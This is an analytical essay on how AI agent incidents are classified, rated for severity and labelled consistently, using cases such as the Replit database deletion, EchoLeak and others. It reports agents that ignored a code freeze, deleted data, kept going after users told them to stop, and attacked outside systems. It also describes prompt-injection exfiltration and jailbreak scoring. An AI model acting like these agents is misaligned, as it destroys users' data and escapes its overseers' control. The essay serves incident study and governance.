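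ATLAS, a catalogue maintained by the US research organisation MITRE, is more clearly about attacks. It grew out of a list of threats that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations compiled in 2020. ATLAS sorts attacks by the adversary's tactics, such as gaining access or extracting data, and by the techniques that serve each one. EchoLeak, a prompt injection used to extract data, fits easily, but the Replit deletion does not fit because there was no adversary.

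### Breakdowns between people and agents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classify what went wrong between an agent and the people who used or encountered it. They drew their cases from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, a similar collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. They selected the cases in four steps:

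1. They started with 3,754 records, 2,249 from AIAAIC and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database.
2. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for an "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates.
3. They checked the news reports behind each record and excluded 135 that didn't involve an agent, 52 in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the problem lay outside the interaction with people.
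4. They classified the remaining 695.

Wang and colleagues also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had not picked up, and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 cases. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omissions seem to affect the totals more than the taxonomy.

To develop the categories, two researchers wrote short descriptions of what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar ones. They then spent more than 16 rounds merging, splitting and redefining the groups. They ended up with 12 modes in three stages:

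- During interaction: unclear agent role, unclear provenance (users can't tell where information came from), limited visibility, insufficient control, and boundary violation (the agent does more than the user asked).
- When something goes wrong: an undetected failure, no time to intervene, an attempt to intervene or hand over to a person that doesn't work, and no effective repair.
- Over time: drift in the agent's behaviour, overextension of the authority that users gave it, and unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency.

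This study counts any system with some autonomy as an agent, so many of the cases involve chatbots and smart speakers. In 453 of the 695 incidents, the user took part in each of the system's contributions. The most common failure mode was boundary violation, with 261 cases, but that total doesn't show how often agents exceed their permissions. It includes, for example, an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional portrait.

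The modes also group cases in a way that may surprise someone looking for a particular type of damage. Wang and colleagues illustrate five different modes with agents that deleted things:

- Replit's agent ignored a freeze (insufficient control).
- Claude Cowork removed a folder of family photographs while its user couldn't see which files it was deleting (limited visibility).
- A Cursor agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds (no time to intervene).
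- An OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop (failed intervention).
- Google's Antigravity agent wiped a drive in a way that made recovery largely impossible (no effective repair).

This is useful to a designer because each case suggests a different improvement, but less useful to an insurer who wants to know how often agents delete data.

### Harms

Schemes that sort by harm record who or what was harmed and how. The best-known one for incidents comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that CSET's harm framework separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. The framework also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur.

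The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* documents an earlier version, which includes physical, psychological and financial harm, and harm to civil liberties and to social or political systems. Two annotators classified each incident independently. They also recorded the system's autonomy, whether harm was narrowly avoided, and three possible causes within the system, so even this scheme covers more than harm.

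MIT's domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject. Its seven domains are:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Sidhu and colleagues group this taxonomy with the harm taxonomies, which is only partly right, because "Malicious actors" describes who is responsible and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" describes a source of trouble. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, found that the taxonomy had no specific categories for physical harm, financial loss or property damage, which policymakers would probably want to know about, so he added ten harm categories based on CSET's work. Four cover physical harm to people and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other six are financial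 loss, privacy infringement, unequal treatment, toxic or malicious content, harm to people's rights, and harm to democratic norms.

### Two cases under five schemes

Sotiropoulos and colleagues classified both cases below, Ezell and colleagues classified only EchoLeak, and Wang and colleagues classified only Replit. The remaining entries are interpretations of the published categories.

| Sorted by | Scheme | Replit | EchoLeak |
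|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Ezell and colleagues | Probably contextual (access to the live database) and cognitive (acting despite the freeze) | System, contextual and cognitive |
| Failure mode | MAST | Disobeying the task specification | No single mode; drifting from the task is close |
| Attack or weakness | OWASP Top 10 | Rogue agents | Agent goal hijack |
| Breakdown between person and agent | Wang and colleagues | Insufficient control | Probably excluded, because there is no documented harm |
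| Harm | Mylius's categories, based on CSET | Damage to property or financial loss | Privacy infringement, as a possible harm only |

EchoLeak is hard to place in MAST because MAST describes how agents' work breaks down, and a prompt injection can disrupt that work in many ways. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a system for monitoring teams of agents, links indirect prompt injection to at least five MAST modes, including disobeying the task specification and ignoring another agent's input. Two reviewers could therefore choose different modes for the same injection without either being wrong.

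Wang and colleagues allow several modes for one incident, so the Replit case could also have more labels than the table gives it. Lemkin learned of the deletion only afterward, so "no time to intervene" seems as accurate as "insufficient control". The deletion also went beyond what he had asked for, which would make it a boundary violation.

Some schemes use similar names for different categories. OWASP's "agent goal hijack" includes EchoLeak. Microsoft's "goal hijacking" is narrower, because the hostile instructions must both appear to serve the legitimate task and redirect the agent's final goal. EchoLeak fits better under Microsoft's "cross-domain prompt injection", which means injection through outside content. Someone who matched the two schemes by name would probably put EchoLeak in the wrong Microsoft category.

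"Misalignment" in MAST means poor coordination between agents, but in OWASP it is a feature of rogue agents, which depart from what people intended. "Specification" also differs in meaning between schemes. In CSETv0, a specification failure means the system's behaviour didn't match the true intentions of its designer or operator. If an agent followed a badly worded instruction exactly, this would be a specification failure in CSETv0, but the agent wouldn't have disobeyed its task specification in MAST.

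Papers don't always agree on what a code number means. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* and *LumiMAS* both describe MAST's mode 2.4 as withholding information, while *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as agents arriving at different interpretations of the same target.

### Whether categories can be exclusive and complete

People who design taxonomies often want categories that cover every case without overlapping, so that each incident is counted exactly once. A regulator could then report what share of incidents came from prompt injection.

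None of the detailed schemes gives each incident only one label. CSETv0 covers 100 incidents, but its annotators assigned 118 labels for causes within the system, including 22 for "unknown or unclear". Wang and colleagues assigned about 1.6 modes per incident, and Pittaras and McGregor assigned more than twice as many causes. Percentages from schemes like these can add up to well over 100, so a reader can't treat them as shares of a whole.

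I see no way around this for causes, and forcing reviewers to choose one would make the record worse.

 

An agent might delete a database both because it disregarded an instruction and because someone had given it access. Removing either cause might have prevented the loss. Mutually exclusive categories are more realistic for simple facts, such as whether an event reached an outside party, and the counts in those categories would add up to the total number of events.

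A scheme can cover every failure by including an "other" category, as MIT's causal taxonomy does. More informative categories tend to leave out more cases. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes agents that settled on a midpoint while trying to reach a consensus, and reports that this failure doesn't cleanly match any single MAST mode. Wang and colleagues leave out failures that occur only among agents, unless the consequences reach people. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a taxonomy can be both exclusive and complete without becoming too coarse to be informative.

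Gaps in a scheme are less harmful if its designers admit them. Cemri and colleagues don't claim that MAST is exhaustive, and Ezell and colleagues recommend letting investigators add new factors. Otherwise, a user might take a missing category as evidence that the failure doesn't happen. For example, a company that checked its agents only against ATLAS would find nothing about accidental deletion.

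### Whether categories last

A scheme also needs to remain usable as the technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on AI methods from before the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. It would still cover every incident, but most of today's incidents would fall under "other", so the categories would provide little information.

GMF avoids this by letting annotators add new tags, and it already included "transformer neural network" in 2022. But nearly every incident involving a language-model agent would now receive that tag, so the tag doesn't help distinguish them.

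Revising the categories keeps them relevant but makes it harder to compare records from different years. Microsoft added its seven modes just over a year after the first version, for good reasons that included the spread of computer-use agents and the publication of 99 CVEs for MCP-related software in 2025. But the first version didn't clearly separate goal hijacking from agent compromise. If a company files the same kind of attack under agent compromise one year and goal hijacking the next, its records will show one problem shrinking and another appearing, even if the attacks haven't changed.

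MAST has changed too. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* calls MAST's first group "specification issues", while *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) calls it "system design issues". *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks on agents' work, leaves out how often each mode occurs because the figures differ between revisions. MIT's domain taxonomy had 23 subdomains when Mylius used it in 2025, and Sidhu and colleagues count 24.

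Wang and colleagues' categories may last longer. Each of the 12 modes appeared in systems with both low and high autonomy, in incidents from 2016 to 2026. For example, a user may be unable to stop a smart speaker or a coding agent. However, most of these incidents involved little autonomy, and the researchers acknowledge that a different mix might have produced different modes. They expect that agents acting for parties with conflicting interests are the most likely to require a new mode.

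Another option is to reclassify old incidents whenever the categories change. Mylius built a tool, partly for this purpose, that uses a language model to classify every report in the AI Incident Database. The tool makes revision much less work, but it misclassifies some incidents and can't recover facts that the original reports left out. Mylius describes the resulting trends as illustrative.

### Whether one taxonomy is enough

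Sidhu and colleagues argue that having several taxonomies is less of a problem than having several definitions. A legal definition determines who must report, so conflicting definitions create conflicting duties. Taxonomies can coexist because they help with different tasks. A developer fixing Copilot needs to know how the email got through, while a privacy regulator needs to know whose data it exposed.

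The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies together. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes combining several classifications in one record, which would sort each incident in sectors such as telecommunications and energy by type, affected system, severity, cause and harm. Agarwal and Nene argue that general taxonomies miss details that matter in these sectors, such as whether a failure affected a core network or a smart meter.

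The argument for several taxonomies is convincing as long as people apply all of them to the same incidents, which takes a lot of work. Sidhu and colleagues note that none of the taxonomies in the AI Incident Database covers the whole database. If one organisation records only causes and another records only harms, nobody can combine their records.

The usual way to compare schemes is with a crosswalk, a table that translates one scheme's categories into another's. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) includes one between MAST and a newer taxonomy for agents that act for different people and keep their information private. The paper calls the translation "many-to-one and approximate". "Scope distortion" in the newer taxonomy corresponds roughly to disobeying the task specification in MAST, but "undiscovered capability" has no MAST counterpart. Three MAST modes, including loss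 of conversation history, have no equivalent in the newer taxonomy because they apply only to agents that share a single process.

If translating from one scheme to another merges two categories, readers can't tell from the new label which category a failure originally had. Categories without a counterpart either disappear or end up under "other".

This loss may be acceptable between two schemes that both sort by failure mode, but a crosswalk can't work between schemes that sort by different things. A case labeled "privacy infringement" could result from a prompt injection, excessive permissions or an agent that misread its instructions, and the cause can't be determined from the label. Someone would have to go back to the facts of the case and classify it again.

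## What severity scales measure

A severity rating can measure either the damage a failure has done or the seriousness of the underlying weakness, and the two can produce very different rankings. EchoLeak, for example, gave attackers a way to take data out of a widely used office assistant, but nobody has documented a victim. It would rank near the bottom of a list ordered by damage and near the top of one ordered by the seriousness of the weakness.

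Scales for AI use "severity" and similar words for at least four quantities:

- Harm done: how badly an event hurt people, property or institutions.
- Danger of a weakness: how much damage someone could do by exploiting it.
- Loss of control: how far AI systems departed from their limits, and how hard it is to stop them.
- Urgency: how quickly people outside the affected organisation need to act.

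A large enough disaster would probably rate highly on all four quantities. The distinction between them matters more for events like the four test cases, where they often differ.

### Harm done

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades harm on five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic. Arcola AI runs a language model that reads reports from the AI Incident Database and assigns the levels. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents. The model gives each incident a separate level for each of 13 types of harm instead of a single score.

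Ten of the types come from the CSET-based list that Mylius used. MIT later added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which roughly means damage to people's ability to work out what is true.

The levels also build on CSET's work, to which MIT added measurable criteria. An older CSET scale on the AI Incident Database website shows what such levels mean in words:

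- Negligible: a minor inconvenience or expense that is easy to remedy.
- Minor: limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties.
- Moderate: injuries without deaths, or a material effect on financial, property, social or political interests or on civil liberties.
- Severe: a small number of people gravely injured or killed, or significant disruption of those interests across a region or country.
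- Critical: the highest level, which includes events that killed many people.

From Minor upward, these levels also include harm that nearly occurred, so an accident that almost killed someone gets the same level as one that did.

MIT's scale also rates an incident Negligible for a type of harm when no harm of that type was reported. If a news story about a leak doesn't mention financial loss, the incident is rated Negligible for financial loss, even if the victims lost money and the reporter didn't ask about it.

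The profiles make it possible to search for incidents that caused several kinds of harm. MIT finds that the number of incidents rated moderate or high severity in more than one category has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. People submit incident reports voluntarily, so some of the increase may come from better reporting.

### How dangerous a weakness is

OWASP publishes AIVSS, a scoring system for weaknesses in AI agents. Version 0.8 (March 2026) starts from a score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. It then adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do, on the theory that the same flaw is more dangerous in an agent that can act on it.

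To calculate the uplift, an assessor scores ten features of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (unrestricted):

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- reasoning that people can't trace
- memory that lasts between sessions
- changing identities or roles
- work with other agents
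- ability to modify itself

An agent scores 0 for acting without approval if a person always approves its actions, 0.5 if it acts alone only in non-critical settings, and 1 if it does so in live or critical systems. The formula is:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the weakness, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

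In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker sends a message through a customer-facing agent, which passes it on to other agents and makes them fail. The CVSS score is 7.1, the features add up to 8, and an exploit exists. The uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 2.25. With no effective protections, the final score is 9.35, which rounds to 9.4 and moves the weakness from High (7.0 to 8.9) to Critical (9.0 and above).

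Strong protections would reduce the same score to 6.3, which is Medium. This is below the original CVSS score of 7.1, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor". Strong protections would reduce even a score of 10 to 6.7, so no well-protected weakness can be High or Critical. The assessor's opinion of the protections can therefore matter more than everything else in the formula. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier for strong protections as provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their protections work.

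The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a related scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to ignore its developer's safety rules. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the scale is meant to be a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the draft Jailbreak Rating Framework is open for comment until December 21, 2026, and that the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

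The draft has four components, each with a score from 0 to 3:

- Capability gain: how much the jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing models and tools already allow.
- Capability scope: how many different kinds of task it works for.
- Ease of deployment: how little skill and manual work it requires.
- Ease of discovery: how easily someone could find it.

The Forum combines these components into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other components can raise or lower the rating. An easy jailbreak that adds no new capability is unimportant on this scale, though a score of zero doesn't mean it is harmless.

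The baseline for capability gain rises as models improve. A jailbreak that scores a 2 in 2026 might score a 0 in 2028 because ordinary tools offer the same capability by then. A moving baseline makes sense for a team deciding what to fix now, but it means scores from different years can't show whether jailbreaks are becoming more dangerous.

The Forum intends developers to share the scale, which would let them compare jailbreaks across different companies' models. The scale rates techniques, so developers couldn't use it to compare incidents. A jailbreak can receive the highest rating before anyone has used it to cause harm, and the Replit deletion would have no rating because no jailbreak was involved.

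### How far people lost control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety group Apollo Research, divide loss of control into three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, but this is difficult and may be very costly.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

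The degree of loss of control depends on severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios involving loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. They used that cost to represent both severity and persistence.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in losses. A 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and the researchers adjusted that figure for inflation. They describe the boundaries between the degrees as inexact.

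Since each scenario has the same cost estimate on both axes, the graph can't show an event that costs little but is hard to stop, or one that costs a lot but is easy to stop. The first combination is particularly relevant to agents, because a group of them might spread through many systems and resist removal for months without doing much damage. Their low cost would make them look easy to contain.

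The scale is also too coarse for current incidents. All 12 scenarios cost at least $30 billion, so none is a deviation. Nothing known about the four test cases suggests losses near $1.4 billion, so all four would be deviations at most. A single deleted database and an attack by about 700 agents would get the same rating. This is reasonable for a scale meant for planning against national disasters, but it doesn't help a safety team compare the events it sees.

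Stix and colleagues also discuss a coding system that wiped a production database after its user told it to change nothing, which appears to be the Replit case. The deletion could count as loss of control under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, because people couldn't reliably direct the system. It wouldn't count under the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires "no clear path to regaining control".

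Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* takes its approach from intelligence agencies, which watch for signs that a threat is developing. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals that succeeds in training but fails or causes harm in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. The evidence for these indicators determines a warning level:

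- Level 0: normal operation, with no indicators.
- Level 1: indicators only in research or controlled evaluations.
- Level 2: isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.
- Level 3: several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern.
- Level 4: widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm.
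- Level 5: a fundamental failure of control, with ineffective corrections, harm at scale and few ways to contain it.

These levels describe the accumulated evidence about AI systems in general, so assigning one to a single incident would be a mistake. The Institute reports evidence of all seven indicators, including in deployed products, which suggests a current level of at least 2.

It is harder to say how much higher the level should be. If Level 4 requires all four of its conditions, it describes a serious and widespread problem, but if any one is enough, a single agent that causes measurable harm would qualify. The Hugging Face case also doesn't fit neatly on either side of the line between Levels 1 and 2, because the agents were in an evaluation but broke into another company's live systems.

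### How urgently others must act

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. An assessor considers them in order:

1. Causation: did AI help cause the incident?
2. Scope: does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Immediate triggers: did AI assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone extract a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or did the developer lose control?
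4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor considers them together.
5. Harm: did it reach Level 4 (Severe) or Level 5 (Catastrophic) in a recognised category?
6. Spread: does containing it require coordination between countries?
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a problem that affects other systems or countries?

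There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The outcome is "escalate" if an incident meets an immediate trigger, or if it causes Level 4 harm and requires coordination across borders.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado explain that the immediate triggers don't require confirmed harm because there may be little time to act and nobody can see the whole chain of events. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen a model but not what the thief does with it.

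The criteria leave out intent because responders rarely know it when they first assess an incident. This makes the criteria easier to apply than the US definition of a control incident, which requires establishing whether an agent acted on instructions.

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents. At each step they asked whether the incident would have triggered a response, given the evidence available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries involved, to see when the outcome would change. The results were:

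- Escalate: the state-linked cyber-espionage that used Claude, mass production of sexualised deepfakes with Grok, psychological harm from chatbots, Russian influence campaigns, and a Russian-linked network that planted disinformation in AI training data.
- Alert: an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for agents, and a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code.
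- Discard: an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement, reported military use of AI to select targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

A case marked "discard" may still involve serious harm. The school shooting was discarded because AI hadn't helped cause it, and the military case because it fell under a scope exclusion. Reading these outcomes as a ranking of harm would put a shooting below an exposed database.

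It is useful to record realised and potential harm separately because a single rating can exaggerate what happened or understate what could have happened. In the Moltbook case, security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens for connected software. Gomez and colleagues rated the realised harm at 2 to 3 out of 5 and the potential harm at 4 to 5.

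The criteria seem to work best for incidents with a clear beginning and an identifiable cause. However, the same researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. Two of the five escalated cases also share an entry in the AI Incident Database.

The criteria also leave unclear how much control a developer has to lose before a government must escalate. The researchers classified the software maintainer's case under loss of control, and loss of control by a developer is an immediate trigger, but the outcome was only an alert. That may be justified, since nobody has identified the agent's operator or model. Gomez and Machado list loss of control among the areas that still need better definitions.

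### Why manipulation and psychological harm are hard to grade

The deepfake and chatbot cases were the hardest to rate on the severity scale. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues rated the overall pattern 4 or 5. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week, or 0.07%, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Most of the individual conversations would fall below any reasonable threshold for an incident.

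Grouping related events helped both cases escalate, but the written scale didn't fully support the result. Gomez and colleagues report that neither case met the scale's measurable criteria for Level 4 in any one category. Both reached Level 3 in several categories, but there was no rule for combining those ratings. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended on the researchers' judgement that the total harm was severe. That judgement may well be right, but another assessor who followed the written criteria could decide differently.

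Existing severity levels describe deaths, injuries and financial losses much better than distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. California's SB 53 uses thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but reaches neither threshold.

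One suggestion is to look at the EU's rules for digital incidents in finance, which use lower thresholds on several measures. These include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, disruption for more than 24 hours, and costs above €100,000. Such thresholds could catch moderate incidents, but someone would still have to decide what counts as an effect. A bank can count the customers who couldn't make a payment, but it is much harder to count the people a chatbot manipulated, because some of them might have changed their minds anyway.

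Reviewers can record psychological and epistemic harm under MIT's new categories. But the tracker rates individual incidents, so it still misses harm that builds up over many small events. The same event can also do more damage to a child or someone with psychosis than to other people, and the scales that Gomez and colleagues examined don't adjust for this.

Some harms are ongoing rather than separate events. If chatbots are always causing psychological harm in many countries, a criterion about international spread would always be met. Constant escalation would soon become meaningless, but never escalating would ignore the problem.

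Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate instead and escalating when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This is their most promising solution, but it depends on data that mainly AI developers have, and developers measure different things. Anthropic, for example, reports the share of conversations with "disempowerment potential", which overlaps with OpenAI's measure but isn't the same.

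### Why levels can't be averaged

Numbered severity levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks events without showing how far apart the levels are. Level 4 is worse than Level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so averages of these scores can be misleading.

Suppose Platform A has one incident at Level 1 and one at Level 4, while Platform B has two at Level 3. The averages are 2.5 and 3, so Platform B looks worse. But someone could just as well number the first four levels 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, because this keeps them in the same order. The averages would then be 500.5 and 100, and Platform A would look much worse. Nothing in the scale determines which numbering is right.

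Averaging across types of harm is no better, because it can rank a catastrophe below an incident that causes only Minor harm. With MIT's 13 types, an incident that is Catastrophic for one type and Negligible for the other 12 averages about 1.3, while an incident that causes Minor harm of every type averages 2.

Using the highest level in any category avoids this mistake, but it does not account for harm spread across several categories, as in the deepfake case. A rule could say that three Level 3 ratings count as one Level 4. Such a rule might be useful, but it would be a decision about how much different harms matter, which data cannot settle. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that putting death, distress and damage to democracy on one scale involves such value judgements.

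OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores and tells them to ignore small differences within a band, so 9.4 and 9.7 are equally urgent. A similar objection applies to the formula. It adds ten features together, which gives them all equal weight and counts "limited" as exactly half of "unrestricted". An agent with limited memory and limited tools therefore gets the same total as one with no memory and unrestricted tools, although the second could probably do more damage.

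### The four test cases in two orders

The ratings below are the author's own illustrations, not official scores. The harm ratings use the older CSET wording but include only harm that occurred. All four cases would rate no higher than "deviation" on Apollo Research's scale, so the control ratings are instead based on how far the agents exceeded their limits and how hard they were to stop.

| Case | Harm done | Harm rank | Loss of control | Control rank |
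|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Moderate: intruders took credentials, private code and some data | 1 | High: about 700 agents took part, and OpenAI noticed about a week later | 1 |
| Replit | Minor: a temporary loss of business data | 2 | Low: one agent broke a freeze on a system it could already change | 3 |
| AISI's tests | Negligible: a limited effect on real people | 3 | Medium: agents targeted outsiders and invented identities, but staff stopped them within an hour of an alert | 2 |
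| EchoLeak | Negligible: no documented harm | 4 | None on the agent's part: an attacker would have directed it | 4 |

Hugging Face ranks first and EchoLeak last both for damage and for how far the agents went beyond what anyone had asked of them. Only the middle of the order changes. Replit's agent did more damage than the agents in AISI's tests, but AISI's agents went much further beyond their instructions.

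Some of these ratings could easily change. Evidence that an attacker had used EchoLeak to steal data would raise its harm rating without affecting its control rating. The Replit loss might be rated Negligible if the recovery was easy enough. EchoLeak's control rating also depends on excluding attacks, even though an assistant that obeys a stranger's email is out of control from the user's point of view.

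Adding the two ranks would give Hugging Face 2, Replit 5, AISI's tests 5 and EchoLeak 8. This would hide the difference that a safety team most needs to see, because Replit and AISI's tests would tie even though they are the two cases whose ranks differ most between the two measures.

### Whether one number is enough

The main argument for a single number is that people have to decide quickly. A security team with 200 open reports needs to know which to read first, and it can't compare 200 profiles with 13 entries each. A single number is also easier to explain to the public. Nuclear authorities, for example, can announce the level of an event on an international scale without describing the reactor.

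Two problems with the same severity score may need different responses. A flaw with a CVSS score of 7.1 in a system with none of the ten agent features also has an AIVSS score of 7.1, and the obvious response is to fix the flaw. OWASP also describes a flaw with a CVSS score of only 2.1 that reaches 7.1 because of what the agent can do. In that case, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's tools, memory or independence rather than focusing on the flaw. The final score doesn't distinguish the two cases, and OWASP doesn't require users to record the numbers behind it.

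Rating severity with a single number also gives companies a reason to focus on whatever is easiest to measure. If that number depended mainly on financial loss, a company could improve its record by preventing expensive accidents while doing little about manipulation or agents that exceed their limits.

Triage requires a decision but not necessarily a number, which weakens the argument from triage. The escalation criteria produce one of three actions without adding anything up. OWASP is developing a similar addition to AIVSS, based on decision trees that take an organisation's circumstances into account. Legal thresholds can work this way too. SB 53 sets alternative thresholds for casualties and property damage, so nobody has to decide how many dollars equal one injury.

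Public communication is a better reason to use a single number, as long as the number measures only one thing. "Moderate harm" fairly summarizes the damage from the Hugging Face attack, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether OpenAI had its agents under control. A public announcement should therefore rate control separately.

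## Whether different people give a case the same label

Two reviewers using the same list of categories can still label a case differently, especially when more than one definition fits, as with the Replit deletion. If this happens often, two companies' records may differ only because different people labelled the cases.

Researchers measure agreement by asking several people to classify the same cases independently and counting how often they choose the same label. If they often disagree, a case's label depends partly on who assigned it. Even when they mostly agree, the labels may be wrong, because reviewers can share a mistake.

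### Correcting for chance

The percentage of matching labels can be misleading, because two reviewers who both use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means reviewers agree perfectly, 0 means they agree as often as they would by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

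Suppose two reviewers label each of 100 incidents "accident" or "attack". Both choose "accident" for 70 and "attack" for 10. They disagree about the other 20, and each chooses "accident" for 10 of those. They therefore agree on 80% of the incidents, and each uses "accident" 80 times. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "accident" in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and "attack" in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

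That figure is much lower than 80% because, of the 30 cases in which at least one reviewer saw an attack, the reviewers agreed there was one in only 10. These records would therefore be a poor basis for studying attacks.

Kappa also depends on how often reviewers use each label, so comparisons between studies are rough. If each reviewer had used both labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

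### Agreement on AI failures

Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, their taxonomy of failures in teams of agents. This is very high, but they developed the taxonomy through repeated agreement studies, so the figure measures how consistently people can apply the categories after much work on the definitions. A reviewer at another company who has only the written list might do worse. A harder test would have new reviewers apply the written definitions to cases that nobody had used to develop them.

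Experts don't always agree well. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged how teams of agents had worked together, including whether the agents had "grounded" their work, which roughly means confirming information instead of assuming it. On that question, the experts' Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.398. They may have disagreed because checking is a matter of degree, so each reviewer has to decide how much is enough.

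Severity may be even harder to label consistently. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents, following the same instructions and using only the reports in the AI Incident Database. The team measured agreement on ordered ratings with a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between levels 1 and 4 more heavily than one between levels 2 and 3. The kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act.

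The second figure is based on only 10 ratings, so it could easily be quite different in another sample. The first is based on 100, because the reviewers rated ten types of harm for each incident, but there were still only two reviewers and 10 incidents. Even so, 0.31 is a worrying result for a scale that people might use to compare companies or decide which events to report.

### What the AI Incident Database's editors found

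*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven years of editing and a collection of more than 750 incidents. Annotators had classified 214 of these under CSET's harm taxonomy and 188 under GMF, which covers technical causes. The editors judged from experience, without measuring a rate, that repeated work on CSET's definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experience to the task.

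They also describe four kinds of ambiguity that arise before anyone chooses a category:

- **Time.** In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care.
- **Repetition.** The same system can fail many people in nearly the same way, and reports of car accidents, for example, often lack the technical details that would distinguish one failure from another.
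- **Harm to society.** YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say whether any one viewer suffered harm.
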